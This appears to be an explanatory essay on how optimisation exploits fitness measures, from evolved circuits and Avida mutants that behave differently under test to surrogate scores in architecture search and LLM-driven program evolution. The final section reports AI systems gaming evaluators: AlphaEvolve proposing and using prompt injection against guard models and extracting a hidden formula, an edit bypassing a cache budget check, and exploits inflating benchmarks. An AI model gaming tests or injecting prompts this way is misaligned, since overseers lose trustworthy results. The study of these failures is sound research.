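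Other circuits also depended on equipment in the laboratory. Some used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working when it was unplugged. Some stopped oscillating when a soldering iron on a nearby bench lost power. In a typical working oscillator, replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. The fitness function measured performance on one board in one room, so depending on that board or room did not lower a circuit's score.

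Bird and Layzell saw the radio as a discovery as well as a failed oscillator. They presented it as only the second device to construct its own sensor in a way that resembled biological evolution. They acknowledged that constraints would make evolved circuits easier to understand, but warned that the same constraints would rule out useful unconventional designs.

### Recognition of the test

Charles Ofria worked with Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete. A program can copy itself faster if it performs certain computing tasks. Ofria wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without having them also evolve to copy faster. So whenever a mutation occurred, he had the system pause, measure the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and delete the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

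Copying rates stayed constant at first, then rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the programs the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the filter let them through. They copied quickly everywhere else.

The filter deleted fast mutants unless something in their code slowed them down on the test inputs. It therefore selected for mutants that behaved differently under test, and they didn't need to be aware of being tested to do so.

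Ofria then gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise because programs evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performs them with probability p passes a single test with probability 1 − p, so half of the mutants with p = 0.5 pass and can copy faster later.

Repeating the test would have only partly solved the problem. Ten independent tests would let through only 0.1% of mutants with a 50% chance of performing the tasks in each test, but 35% of those with a 10% chance. Stricter testing would therefore have favoured programs that performed the tasks less often, with a smaller advantage each time.

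Ofria eventually fixed the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any program that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestor. Because this measured programs under the conditions in which they competed, there was no separate test for them to detect.

### Can a reward for partial progress open a loophole?

Layzell's reward for signal strength is an example of shaping, which means giving credit for partial progress before any candidate can do the task. Bird and Layzell blamed this reward for the radio, because it favored amplifiers even when their output was only noise. If they were right, shaping used to overcome deception can create misspecification, because the credit that helps a search get started also goes to candidates that may never do the task.

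The six invented prompts from earlier show when this happens. Even with U as the fitness function, a search that starts at candidate 3 gets stuck at candidate 1, because it would have to go through the low-scoring candidate 4 to reach candidate 5. Suppose the designer adds a bonus to candidate 4's score, and the search always takes the best available step.

| Bonus for candidate 4 | Search stops at | U of the result |
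|---|---|---|
| 0 | Candidate 1 | 55 |
| 20 | Candidate 5 | 80 |
| 50 | Candidate 4 | 40 |

Any bonus between 10 and 40 points solves the problem. A smaller bonus leaves candidate 2 as the better step, while a larger one makes candidate 4 the highest-scoring prompt. The designer would need to know the scores on both sides of the dip to choose a safe bonus, and with those scores could pick candidate 5 directly.

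The radio fits this argument less neatly than Bird and Layzell's explanation suggests. The constant k converts 25 kHz to 3, so a perfect frequency earns 3 points. If a is in volts, a radio circuit with a 50-millivolt output earned only 0.05 points for signal strength. Nearly all of a high score must then have come from the frequency term, which could not distinguish a signal the circuit generated from one it received.

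The reward for signal strength probably mattered earlier in the search. The measuring equipment registered a frequency only if the signal was stronger than 10 millivolts, and below that level the score depended only on signal strength. Selection therefore favoured amplifiers, and a good amplifier with an accidental aerial can work as a radio. On this reading, the original goal was flawed, and shaping made it possible for the search to reach that flaw. Layzell's first fitness function was also flat rather than deceptive.

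A reinforcement learning example shows more clearly how a shaping reward can create an exploit. Dharna and colleagues report an account by Mikayel Samvelyan, whose team trained agents to fight battles in StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging enemy units. Some enemy units have shields that recover over time. Instead of destroying these units, the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. The agents would have gained nothing from this cycle if they had lost as much reward for each shield point recovered as they received for each point of damage.

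But agents still exploited the reward in experiments without the shaping. They left the area where they could control their units, and the game's built-in player took over and fought well enough to earn the reward. The researchers had to change what happened at the boundary.

Designers sometimes have little choice but to reward a proxy. In the dungeon game NetHack, a program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing. Designers commonly use the game score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly, without making progress towards winning.

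Shaping has also worked. The same reward for signal strength that led to the radio produced true oscillators in 10 of Layzell's 20 runs, with a frequency within 1% of the target and an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Peter Bentley evolved tables using separate rewards for a flat top, stability under a load and low weight. The search produced several usable designs, and somebody built one that was used for nearly two decades. Bentley's rewards covered most of what makes a table useful, so a design could hardly score well on all of them without being a table. A strong signal, by contrast, is only one requirement for an oscillator, and many other circuits can produce it.

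Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the game Pokémon Red, rewarding it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before to encourage it to explore. The agent stayed in the starting town, where moving water and flowers kept producing new images. When Whidden required a larger difference between screens for the reward, the agent explored the rest of the map.

Laura Grabowski's experiment is harder to classify. She evolved programs to follow a trail of nutrients, with credit for each part of the trail they reached and a penalty for stepping off it. The programs could not sense where the trail ended, so she expected even the best to take one step too many. One run produced a program that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. Lehman and colleagues present this as an elegant and valid solution, which it is if the goal was to follow that trail. If she had wanted a general trail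 follower, the counter would be an exploit, like the networks that relied on alternating food and poison, because a fixed count would fail on a trail of another length.

### How common are exploits?

Neither collection shows how often evolved systems exploit their fitness measures, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing surprising happened. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists and chose what they called the "greatest hits" from more than 90 submissions. They released a first version with 27 anecdotes in 2018 and published the collection in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. Some of the stories are about exploits, while others describe valid solutions or parallels with biology.

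The 2026 sequel has 26 anecdotes, 16 new and 10 from public sources. Its call for contributions was for surprising behaviour, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", which selected for exploits even more directly. Most of its cases come from reinforcement learning and language models, including some with a language model as the judge.

The published literature probably has the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually leave out the failures that led to their final, successful experiments. They believe that digital evolution most often surprises people because the actual selection criteria differ from the intended ones. This is the judgement of experienced researchers, not a measurement, and they suggest surveying the field to find out how often surprises occur.

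Layzell's result comes closest to a rate for how often evolved systems score well without doing the task, but it covers only one task on one machine. Half of his runs succeeded, and Bird and Layzell do not say how many of the others produced radios.

Anecdotes can also change as people retell them, even in a carefully checked collection. The sequel's account of the radio describes a real exploit, but it is neater than Bird and Layzell's own account. In the sequel, the search produced a single circuit with near-perfect fitness, and the researchers left out capacitors to force it towards an unusual solution. Bird and Layzell described several circuits with high fitness, and said they omitted capacitors because these were difficult to put on chips.

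Dharna and colleagues note that similar exploits keep appearing under different methods. A quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate for each kind of behaviour, found a way for a six-legged robot to walk upside down on its elbows. A later method that combined this approach with reinforcement learning produced a humanoid that slid along on its hips. Dharna and colleagues take this as support for the claim that such behaviour is the norm. The resemblance is good evidence that exploits do not depend on one particular algorithm. Because the researchers chose both cases for being surprising, however, they are weak evidence of how often exploits occur.

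The known cases also tend to be conspicuous. Feldt became suspicious because the scores were nearly perfect too soon, and Krcah became suspicious because scores had risen almost tenfold. Ellefsen's team noticed that the networks were too simple for the task. None of them would have had a reason to investigate if an exploit had raised a score by only 2%.

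## How well do cheap tests of a neural network design predict its final quality?

An error of 2% in a fitness score can decide the result of an architecture search, because the best candidates often differ by less than one percentage point. Tests that use little compute make such errors likely, but few searches can do without them. The search by Real and colleagues trained each network for only 25 epochs and still used about 3,150 GPU days, where a GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day.

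Designers can choose among several kinds of surrogate. They can train each candidate for fewer epochs, or shrink the network, the images or the training set. They can train one large network that contains every candidate, so the candidates share weights. They can train a few candidates fully and fit a model to predict the others' results. They can also compute a "zero-cost" score from a network's structure and initial weights, before any training.

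Researchers usually judge a surrogate by whether it ranks candidates in the same order as full training does. Even a surrogate that matched this order perfectly would reproduce any misspecification in the full-training score.

### A good correlation with the wrong winner

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Take every pair of candidates and check whether both rankings put the same one first. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree among n candidates, then

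τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. The table shows five invented networks and two tests that take little compute.

| Network | Accuracy after full training | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.0 | 84 | 86 |
| B | 94.6 | 83 | 85 |
| C | 94.1 | 86 | 82 |
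| D | 93.5 | 81 | 80 |
| E | 92.8 | 79 | 84 |

Five networks make ten pairs. Test 1 ranks C above both A and B, so it gets two pairs wrong and its tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Test 2 ranks E above C and D, so it also gets two pairs wrong and has the same tau. But a designer who trusts test 1 picks C and loses 0.9 percentage points, while one who trusts test 2 picks the best network.

Many studies report Spearman's coefficient instead. It uses the difference dᵢ between each candidate's two ranks:

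ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Both tests have a Spearman coefficient of 0.7, so this measure doesn't distinguish them either. The gain from selecting on a proxy is proportional to its correlation with true quality only if the relationship holds among the highest scores, which neither coefficient measures.

### Shorter training and smaller networks

Real and colleagues made their final choice using a longer test than the quick one in the search. They enlarged the 20 best architectures from each search and trained each for 600 epochs, a total of 12,000 epochs per search, compared with 500,000 in the search itself. They ran five searches each with evolution, reinforcement learning and random choice. Evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random choice, and the evolved networks needed less computation than those from reinforcement learning for similar accuracy. One evolved architecture,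 AmoebaNet-A, reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, when scaled up to 469 million parameters. The search had used only CIFAR-10, which contains much smaller images.

Their rule of removing the oldest candidate also gave some protection against lucky scores. Because the algorithm trained every descendant afresh, a design that had scored well by chance would probably disappear. Real and colleagues tested this explanation on a toy problem where noise was the only difficulty, and the age rule did better there too. But the rule can't correct a consistent error. For example, a network that learns quickly and then stops improving will look good after 25 epochs every time it is trained.

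*EcoNAS* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a short training run ranking two networks in the wrong order. After 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, the first network had an accuracy of 86.21% and the second had 82.42%. After 600 epochs, the first had 94.58% and the second had 95.27%. A search that used the 30-epoch results would have chosen the worse network because it led by almost four points at that stage.

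Zhou and colleagues tested which shortcuts preserve rank by generating 50 random networks and comparing their ranking after full training with their ranking under 200 settings that used less compute. For the same number of training steps, using all the data for fewer epochs ranked the networks more reliably than using part of the data for more epochs. Lowering image resolution usually made the ranking less reliable, while reducing the number of channels, which sets how many features each layer computes, tended to make it more reliable. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because smaller networks overfit less, and overfitting disturbs the ranking.

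They then ran the same evolutionary search with three settings. Full training used 36 channels, images of 32 × 32 pixels and 600 epochs.

| Cheap setting | Spearman | GPU days | Error of final network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 channels, 32 × 32 pixels, all data, 20 epochs | 0.65 | 21 | 3.20% |
| 12 channels, 16 × 16 pixels, half the data, 60 epochs | 0.79 | 12 | 2.85% |
| 8 channels, 8 × 8 pixels, all data, 60 epochs | 0.85 | 8 | 2.62% |

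The setting that used the least compute was also the most accurate, so a designer doesn't always have to give up accuracy to save compute. Three searches are too few to show how much of the lower error came from better ranking, but the results are in the expected order.

The search with the best setting tested about 1,000 networks. It trained every new one for 20 epochs, then gave the better ones 20 more, and the best of those another 20. Zhou and colleagues report that this search took 400 times less computing than the one by Real and colleagues. A factor of 20 comes from testing 1,000 networks instead of 20,000, and the rest from using less computing per test. Zhou and colleagues also report a Spearman coefficient of 0.70 for the setting Real and colleagues used. That figure is approximate, because they describe those networks as having two cells per stack, whereas Real and colleagues report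 three.

These coefficients come from random networks, but a search soon moves on to networks it has selected. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) compared random and selected networks on the task of labelling every pixel of an image. The study trained 20 random architectures and 20 chosen by a trained controller, first briefly and then for longer. The Spearman coefficient between the rankings after short and longer training was 0.904 for the random architectures and 0.734 for the chosen ones. With only 20 in each group, the difference could be chance, but selection on a proxy should lower the correlation among the candidates it keeps.

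### Shared weights and random search

Weight sharing saves far more computation. The designer builds one large network that contains every candidate architecture, trains it once, and scores each candidate by switching on only its part. The whole search then takes about as much computation as training a single network. But weights trained to serve many architectures at once may suit some better than others, for reasons unrelated to how well each would do with its own weights.

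In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) compared search methods with random choice from the same set of architectures. They found that leading methods did no better on average than random choice, and that weight sharing distorted the ranking of candidates so much that it no longer reflected their true performance. A summary by Vitalab (2019), a site that reviews research papers, adds that Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was close to zero in all ten runs.

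The failure to beat random choice could mean that the architectures were all about equally good, in which case a poor ranking would matter little, or that the shared weights ranked them badly. The evidence favours the second explanation. The differences between architectures did not come from random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices in training), but changing the seed greatly altered the shared-weight ranking.

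*Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found that ranking networks using shared weights gave results that had some correlation with the true ranking but varied from run to run. The network these rankings put first was between 15th and 19th in the true ranking.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, asked how much the search method improved results. They noted that earlier comparisons, including the one by Real and colleagues, had not let random search reduce computation by stopping weak candidates early. With early stopping, random search found a network with a 2.85% error on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading weight-sharing method. The two were also almost equal on a standard language-modelling test that used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Random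 search scored 56.4 and ENAS 56.3.

Shared weights must have carried some information about quality in the search spaces that Li and Talwalkar used, even if they carried almost none in the one that Yu and colleagues studied. When Li and Talwalkar added shared weights to random search, the results improved on both tests, and the language result was the best published at the time. Older results are hard to judge more precisely, because none of the 12 papers on new search methods that Li and Talwalkar checked had supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

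### Scores before training

A zero-cost score takes seconds to compute. One of them, nwot, passes a small batch of images through an untrained network and measures how differently the network responds to each. Another, synflow, uses no images and measures how well a signal passes through the initial weights. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) computed 13 such scores on 28 tasks, at an average of 2.6 seconds each. For comparison, it included the number of parameters and the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs), which require no theory.

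Across all the tasks, nwot and FLOPs had the highest rank correlations with accuracy. Several scores that did well on NAS-Bench-201, a popular set of networks, did worse on average than the two counts elsewhere. *FEAR* (2021) likewise found that scores computed without data did not carry over from one dataset to another, and that several recent scores ranked networks less well as training progressed.

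Many of the scores largely measure network size. In a set of networks called NAS-Bench-301, the number of parameters had a correlation of 0.95 with nwot but only 0.47 with actual accuracy. In another set, NAS-Bench-101, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.09. An evolutionary search with nwot as its fitness function would therefore tend to produce larger networks, whether or not they were more accurate.

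Krishnakumar and colleagues tried to correct such biases by dividing each score f by the feature it favoured:

f′(a) = f(a) / (b(a) + C)

where b(a) is the size or other feature of architecture a, and C is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. For synflow on one task, a moderate correction raised the correlation with accuracy from 0.68 to 0.71. Removing the bias completely lowered it to 0.64, because larger networks in that set really were somewhat better. In a more extreme case, nwot favoured networks with more convolutions (layers of image filters) than pooling operations. Removing that preference cut its correlation with accuracy from 0.49 to 0.03, so almost everything it predicted had come from the bias.

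A score can correlate well with final accuracy across a search space and still miss the best networks. *ZAPS* (Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun, 2026) compared 13 scores on NAS-Bench-201, which contains the accuracy after training of all 15,625 networks in its search space. On CIFAR-10, nwot had the highest Spearman correlation with accuracy, at 0.775, but the 200 networks with the highest nwot included none of the 100 most accurate. A random draw of 200 would include about one on average. If the scores and accuracies had followed a joint normal distribution with the same Spearman coefficient, the 200 would have included about half of the top 100.

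Fully training nwot's top 200 networks would yield a worse network than training 200 chosen at random. The best of nwot's 200 was about 0.8 percentage points below the best network in the set, compared with 0.6 for random search. Synflow had a lower overall correlation, but its top 200 included 22 of the true top 100 and the best network of all. The high correlation for nwot mostly reflects how well it separates poor networks from average ones.

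Combining the scores by simple formulas did not help. When Touayouch and colleagues multiplied each network's ranks on all 13 scores, the resulting top 200 again included none of the true top 100. Scores that measure nearly the same thing repeat each other's errors. Parameter count and FLOPs, for instance, had a correlation of 0.996, so including both was almost the same as counting one twice.

Researchers have since begun to evolve the scores themselves. *Bi-EZP* (2026) uses a language model to write and improve programs that compute zero-cost scores. It reports a higher Kendall's tau than the methods it compares against, including in five families of image networks. A higher tau is useful, but it doesn't rule out the failure that Touayouch and colleagues found with nwot, because tau also gives equal weight to every pair of networks.

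### Learned predictors and false optima

A predictor trained on networks with known accuracies can learn how much weight to give each score. Krishnakumar and colleagues trained one on 100 networks and tested it on 1,000 others. The Spearman coefficient was 0.640 when the predictor used only a description of each architecture, 0.908 when they added the 13 zero-cost scores, and 0.907 with the scores alone. The same scores failed when combined by a fixed formula, which, unlike the predictor, was not fitted to known accuracies.

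In surrogate-assisted evolution, a predictor of this kind supplies some or all of the fitness values. The designer first evaluates a few candidates with the true fitness function, which in architecture search usually means training them fully, and fits the predictor to the results. Evolution then selects candidates by their predicted fitness. Because a prediction takes almost no compute, the search can score thousands of candidates between full evaluations.

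The danger is a false optimum, a peak in the predictor's landscape that doesn't exist in the true one. Suppose a designer has trained networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers, and their accuracies are 80%, 86% and 90%. The curve

accuracy = 72 + 4.5x − 0.25x²

passes exactly through all three points, where x is the number of layers. It peaks at nine layers with a predicted accuracy of 92.25%. But suppose that networks this deep train badly, and the true accuracy is 82%. Evolution on the predictor alone will settle on nine layers, however long it runs.

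In the early 2000s, Yaochu Jin and colleagues developed a remedy called evolution control. The algorithm keeps using the true function during the search, either for some candidates in every generation or for every candidate in some generations, and refits the predictor to the new results. In the example, one true evaluation of the nine-layer network is enough to remove the false peak. Among whole numbers of layers, a cubic curve through all four points is highest at six layers, where its value is 90%.

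The choice of which candidates to re-evaluate also matters. Testing those with the highest predictions exposes false optima, but it does nothing for a good network that the predictor wrongly scores low, because such a network never gets a true test. ZAPS deals with this in two ways. With a budget of 200 fully trained networks, it uses the first 50 to fit three predictors. It picks half of these from the region that zero-cost scores favour and spreads the other half over the whole search space. It then trains two batches of 75, choosing the networks with the highest value of

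μ + 0.5σ

where μ is the average prediction and σ measures how much the three predictors disagree. A network can therefore earn a true test because its quality is uncertain.

On CIFAR-10, the search with a predictor found 52% of the true top 100 designs. Regularized evolution, Real and colleagues' method, found 27% with the same number of full evaluations and no predictor. Touayouch and colleagues wrote their own versions of the competing methods but checked them against published results. On the harder NAS-Bench-101, the predictions had a Spearman coefficient of only 0.62, but the method still found 31.5% of the top 100, against 7.2% for regularized evolution. A mediocre predictor can be valuable if the search keeps checking its predictions.

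### The discovery of Lion

Final quality was harder to predict in the search that produced the Lion optimiser than in a typical architecture search. In an architecture search, a design that works in a small network usually only has to work in a larger one of the same kind. An optimiser also has to work on other architectures, on other data and in training runs thousands of times longer.

Chen and colleagues represented each optimiser as a short program built from 45 mathematical functions. A mutation could insert a statement, delete one or change one of its inputs. Good programs were so rare that the best of more than two million random samples was still far worse than AdamW, the standard optimiser. The team therefore filled the starting population of 1,000 with copies of AdamW. At each step, they mutated a copy of the better of two programs drawn at random. The system skipped any new program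 that was equivalent to one it had already tested. By the end of a search, these made up about 89% of new programs, so skipping them cut the computation roughly tenfold. The searches still took about 3,000 days of time on Google's TPU chips.

The search overfitted to its small tasks, but the timing varied widely. In 50 runs, about half began to overfit early, while others did so only near the end. The later a run began to overfit, the better its programs performed on larger tasks. Fitness on the small tasks did not indicate that a run was overfitting.

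Chen and colleagues therefore added a selection step after the search, called funnel selection. They took the programs with the highest fitness and tested them on a task ten times larger. Only those that beat the baseline there went on to a task 100 times larger. This saves compute because few programs reach the larger tests. However, funnel selection cannot recover an optimiser that did poorly on the small tasks but would have done well on large ones, much as a 30-epoch test would discard the better of Zhou and colleagues' two networks.

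The team then simplified the surviving program by hand. They removed statements that had little effect on the results, including an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine, partly because they expected simpler programs to generalise better. The result was Lion. For each weight w with slope g and running average m, it computes

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − η(u + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

where η is the step size and λ controls how strongly weights shrink towards zero. The sign function turns every positive number into 1 and every negative number into −1. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight and Lion keeps one, so Lion needs less memory.

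Lion worked on tasks far larger than any in the funnel, but its advantage depended on the task. The table gives some of Chen and colleagues' results, where higher scores are better. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. Augmentation means randomly altering the training images to make the network more robust.

| Task | Standard optimiser | Lion |
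|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 76.34 | 76.45 |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 75.48 | 77.44 |
| ViT-B/16 with strong augmentation | 80.12 | 80.77 |
| Language model with 7.5 billion parameters, text-generation tasks | 24.1 | 24.7 |

In language modelling, a result at one scale can mislead about another. On two academic datasets, the optimiser Lion reached lower perplexity than AdamW with models of 110 million to 731 million parameters. It matched AdamW's result 1.5 to 1.6 times faster for the medium-sized models, and twice as fast for the largest model on one dataset. This trend did not hold when Chen and colleagues trained models of 1.1 billion to 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. They saw no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor, another standard optimiser. The larger models did slightly better on benchmarks with Lion, but Chen and colleagues consider perplexity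 arguably the more reliable measure. They think that large, high-quality datasets reduce the differences between optimisers. They also expect Lion to have no advantage at batch sizes below 64.

Google used Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search ads. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still describes it as using less memory than the Adam family and performing as well or better on several large tasks. The survey bases the performance claim on earlier publications, so it adds little independent evidence that Lion beats a well-tuned AdamW.

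There is less evidence on low-compute tests for language models than for image networks. *How Powerful are Performance Predictors* compared 31 prediction methods and included one set of language-modelling networks, trained on the small Penn Treebank dataset. Touayouch and colleagues mention LPZero, a 2024 method that evolves zero-cost scores for language models, but their own tests, like those in *Bi-EZP*, used image networks. A designer of language models can't assume that the correlations found in image networks hold for transformers trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. The designer has to measure the correlation again by training some candidates at several sizes and checking whether their ranking changes.

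## What goes wrong when language models write the candidate programs?

When the candidates are programs, the evaluator has to run code that nobody has checked. GenProg's random edits once produced a program that deleted the files holding the correct answers. A language model can write hundreds of lines that work together, which makes both good programs and some exploits easier to find.

### From prompt to archive

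FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, and OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, all repeat much the same cycle. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe it for AlphaEvolve:

1. The system draws a parent program from an archive of past candidates, favouring those with high scores.
2. It builds a prompt from the parent, other good programs and a description of the task, which may include expert advice.
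3. The language model proposes an edit to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and computes its score.
5. The system stores the new program with its score, and draws the next parent.

FunSearch evolved a single function of at most 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve a file of several hundred lines using thousands of samples from a stronger model. Its evaluations can also run for hours on specialised hardware, while FunSearch's had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor.

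Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, mostly to evolve programs that search for an object, such as a large set of points with some property. Each program gets a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on the quality of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can then produce a program that quickly tests millions of objects. But if the evaluator wrongly accepts an object, every later program starts from that object and has to beat its score.

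### How a model's knowledge helps it find loopholes

Some exploits need several changes that achieve nothing separately. Suppose an exploit needs three, and a random mutation makes each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Selection doesn't favor programs with only one or two of the changes, so random mutation has to make all three at once, which takes a billion attempts on average. A language model that has learned what the changes do together might write all three once in 500 attempts. The Jump functions also required several changes at once, and a model's knowledge can reduce the number of attempts needed to find either a good solution or an exploit.

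Georgiev and colleagues invented a logic puzzle that shows how extreme this can get. Three guards stand in front of three doors, which hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. Each guard follows a different rule about when to lie. An evolved program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door, and its fitness was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. Cheap language models played the guards.

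Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that would always win $110 if the guards followed their rules. The strategy averaged only $83, because the cheap models playing the guards couldn't reliably answer its convoluted questions. The model writing the programs first tried simpler wording, which raised the average to $94. It then proposed, in writing, to use prompt injection, which means giving a model text that makes it drop its instructions. After several more attempts, a program that told the guards to abandon their roles averaged $110.

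The evaluator ranked an exploit above a correct solution. Random changes to the wording would have been very unlikely to produce a coherent instruction to the guards. A written proposal to attack the simulation is close to adversarial Goodhart, the deliberate gaming of a measure.

In another of their experiments, programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. They could pay to question a cheap language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve found questions that made the model reveal the formula, and the best programs then competed on how quickly they could extract it. Georgiev and colleagues restricted the model to answering yes or no, which stopped it from revealing the formula, but many of its answers were wrong.

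Dharna and colleagues report a similar problem in ACES, a system that generated programming puzzles and archived them by the skills they required. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled them. The first added comments claiming that simple code needed advanced skills, and the second copied these claims into its labels. The developers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code. Dharna and colleagues also describe Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, which came to fool the model that judged its results.

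### The missing slice

An exploit can also be a very small edit. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to reduce the memory that language models need. As a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value (KV) cache, which can take up more memory than the model's weights. The evolved programs selected which tokens' results to discard. Fitness was accuracy on RULER, a benchmark that tests models on long texts.

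In two runs, the winning program scored 95.6 on the full benchmark while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with its whole cache. Poudel and colleagues found the scores suspiciously close, so they checked which tokens the programs kept and found that both had kept all of them.

The language model had caused this by deleting `[-k:]` from the original program. The original called a function that rearranges the tokens so that the k highest-scoring ones come last, then used `[-k:]` to keep only those k. With five tokens and a budget of two, the function might return 3, 1, 5, 4, 2, and the original program would keep tokens 4 and 2. Without `[-k:]`, the program would return all five. The evaluator never compared the number of tokens returned with the budget.

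With the missing code restored, one program scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. Their faulty versions had the same score, so selection could not have favored the better policy. FRC, the policy that Poudel and colleagues recommend, scored 84.6 under the same conditions.

The same exploit appeared in a later run, although Poudel and colleagues had tried to protect the selection code from edits. They had left it outside the comments that mark which part of the code OpenEvolve may change. But OpenEvolve's default prompt doesn't mention these markers, and the step that applies edits doesn't reject changes outside them.

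By iteration 1,073, this run had found a genuine policy that scored 90.7 on the search's own test, within about half a point of FRC. At iteration 1,264, the language model deleted `[-k:]` from the supposedly protected code. The resulting program scored 95.6 and became the new best, and the search discarded the genuine policy. Poudel and colleagues reported the program from iteration 1,073 as the run's result.

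Deleting five characters doesn't require much understanding, and GenProg's random edits could have done the same. The deletion looks like an ordinary programming mistake that selection then favored. Poudel and colleagues recommend a model with stronger reasoning, which they expect to be more likely to respect unenforced limits. The guard puzzle casts doubt on this, because the model's reasoning there led it to attack the simulation.

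### An audit of 600 runs

The loop chooses high-scoring exploits as parents and also puts them into prompts for editing other programs, where the language model may copy them. Exploits could therefore spread even faster than the takeover times for selection alone suggest.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) measured how much such exploits inflate results. The team analysed 600 logged runs, with 40 runs (seeds) of 200 iterations for each combination of five tasks and three search methods. The methods were OpenEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its own selection rule; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search during the run.

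Three of the tasks came from computer systems. PRISM schedules requests to a language-model service, Cloudcast plans how to send data to many destinations at low cost, and the third puts 300 transactions in an order that gives high throughput. The other two were geometry problems. One was to pack circles into a square, and the other, the Heilbronn problem, was to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

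As a baseline, Oved and colleagues had the same language model, GPT-5 mini, write 8,000 programs for each task from the task description alone. This is independent sampling, because the prompt never includes an earlier program or its score.

AdaEvolve's best program for transaction scheduling scored 5.06 times as high as the baseline, but it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. The evaluator measured throughput but did not check that the schedule was complete.

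Oved and colleagues reran the leading programs, both evolved and independent, and credited each run only with its best program that placed every transaction. AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02, and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's ratio stayed at 1.04 because the best program from each of its 40 runs was valid. The highest score on this task fell from 21,277 before the audit to about 4,400 after it.

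In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates got the same score as that exploit. The highest-scoring program was an exploit in only 3 of the 120 runs on this task, but that was enough to determine the headline result because researchers report the best of many runs. At this rate of 1 in 40, the best of 40 runs has a 64% chance of being an exploit.

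The table shows what the evaluators accepted on each task.

| Task | Accepted despite | Runs whose best program failed the check | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Placing 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | Ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | Sending no data | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | Reporting a false price | 2 of 113 | Ratio fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
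| PRISM | Serving 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | None, because a filter removed them |
| Circle packing | Nothing found | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn | Nothing found | 0 of 120 | None |

The false costs on Cloudcast were the hardest to detect. The simulator calculated each plan's cost from network data that the plan itself supplied, so a program could deliver everything and still report a fraction of the true cost. Rerunning the program gave the same false cost. Oved and colleagues found the problem only by comparing the plan's network with the one in the task.

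They also argue that evolution usually gets a larger budget than the sampling it is compared with. A prompt for an edit includes the parent and part of the archive, so each evolved candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the task and method, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. A researcher can therefore draw about six independent samples with the tokens needed for one evolved candidate.

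After the audit and at equal token cost, evolution's advantage over independent sampling was 5% or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, including one where independent sampling did slightly better. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where evolution's advantage was 23% to 28%. Oved and colleagues think that editing a good program keeps improving it on this problem, while on the other four problems starting over works almost as well.

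The audit changed the largest result far more than matching token use did. AdaEvolve's ratio on transaction scheduling was 5.06 whether the comparison matched the number of candidates or token use, because the search found the exploit early. After Oved and colleagues removed the exploits, evolution's average advantage across all 15 combinations was 9% at equal numbers of candidates and 7% at equal token use. The evolved programs had beaten independent samples only slightly on most tasks, even with the larger budget.

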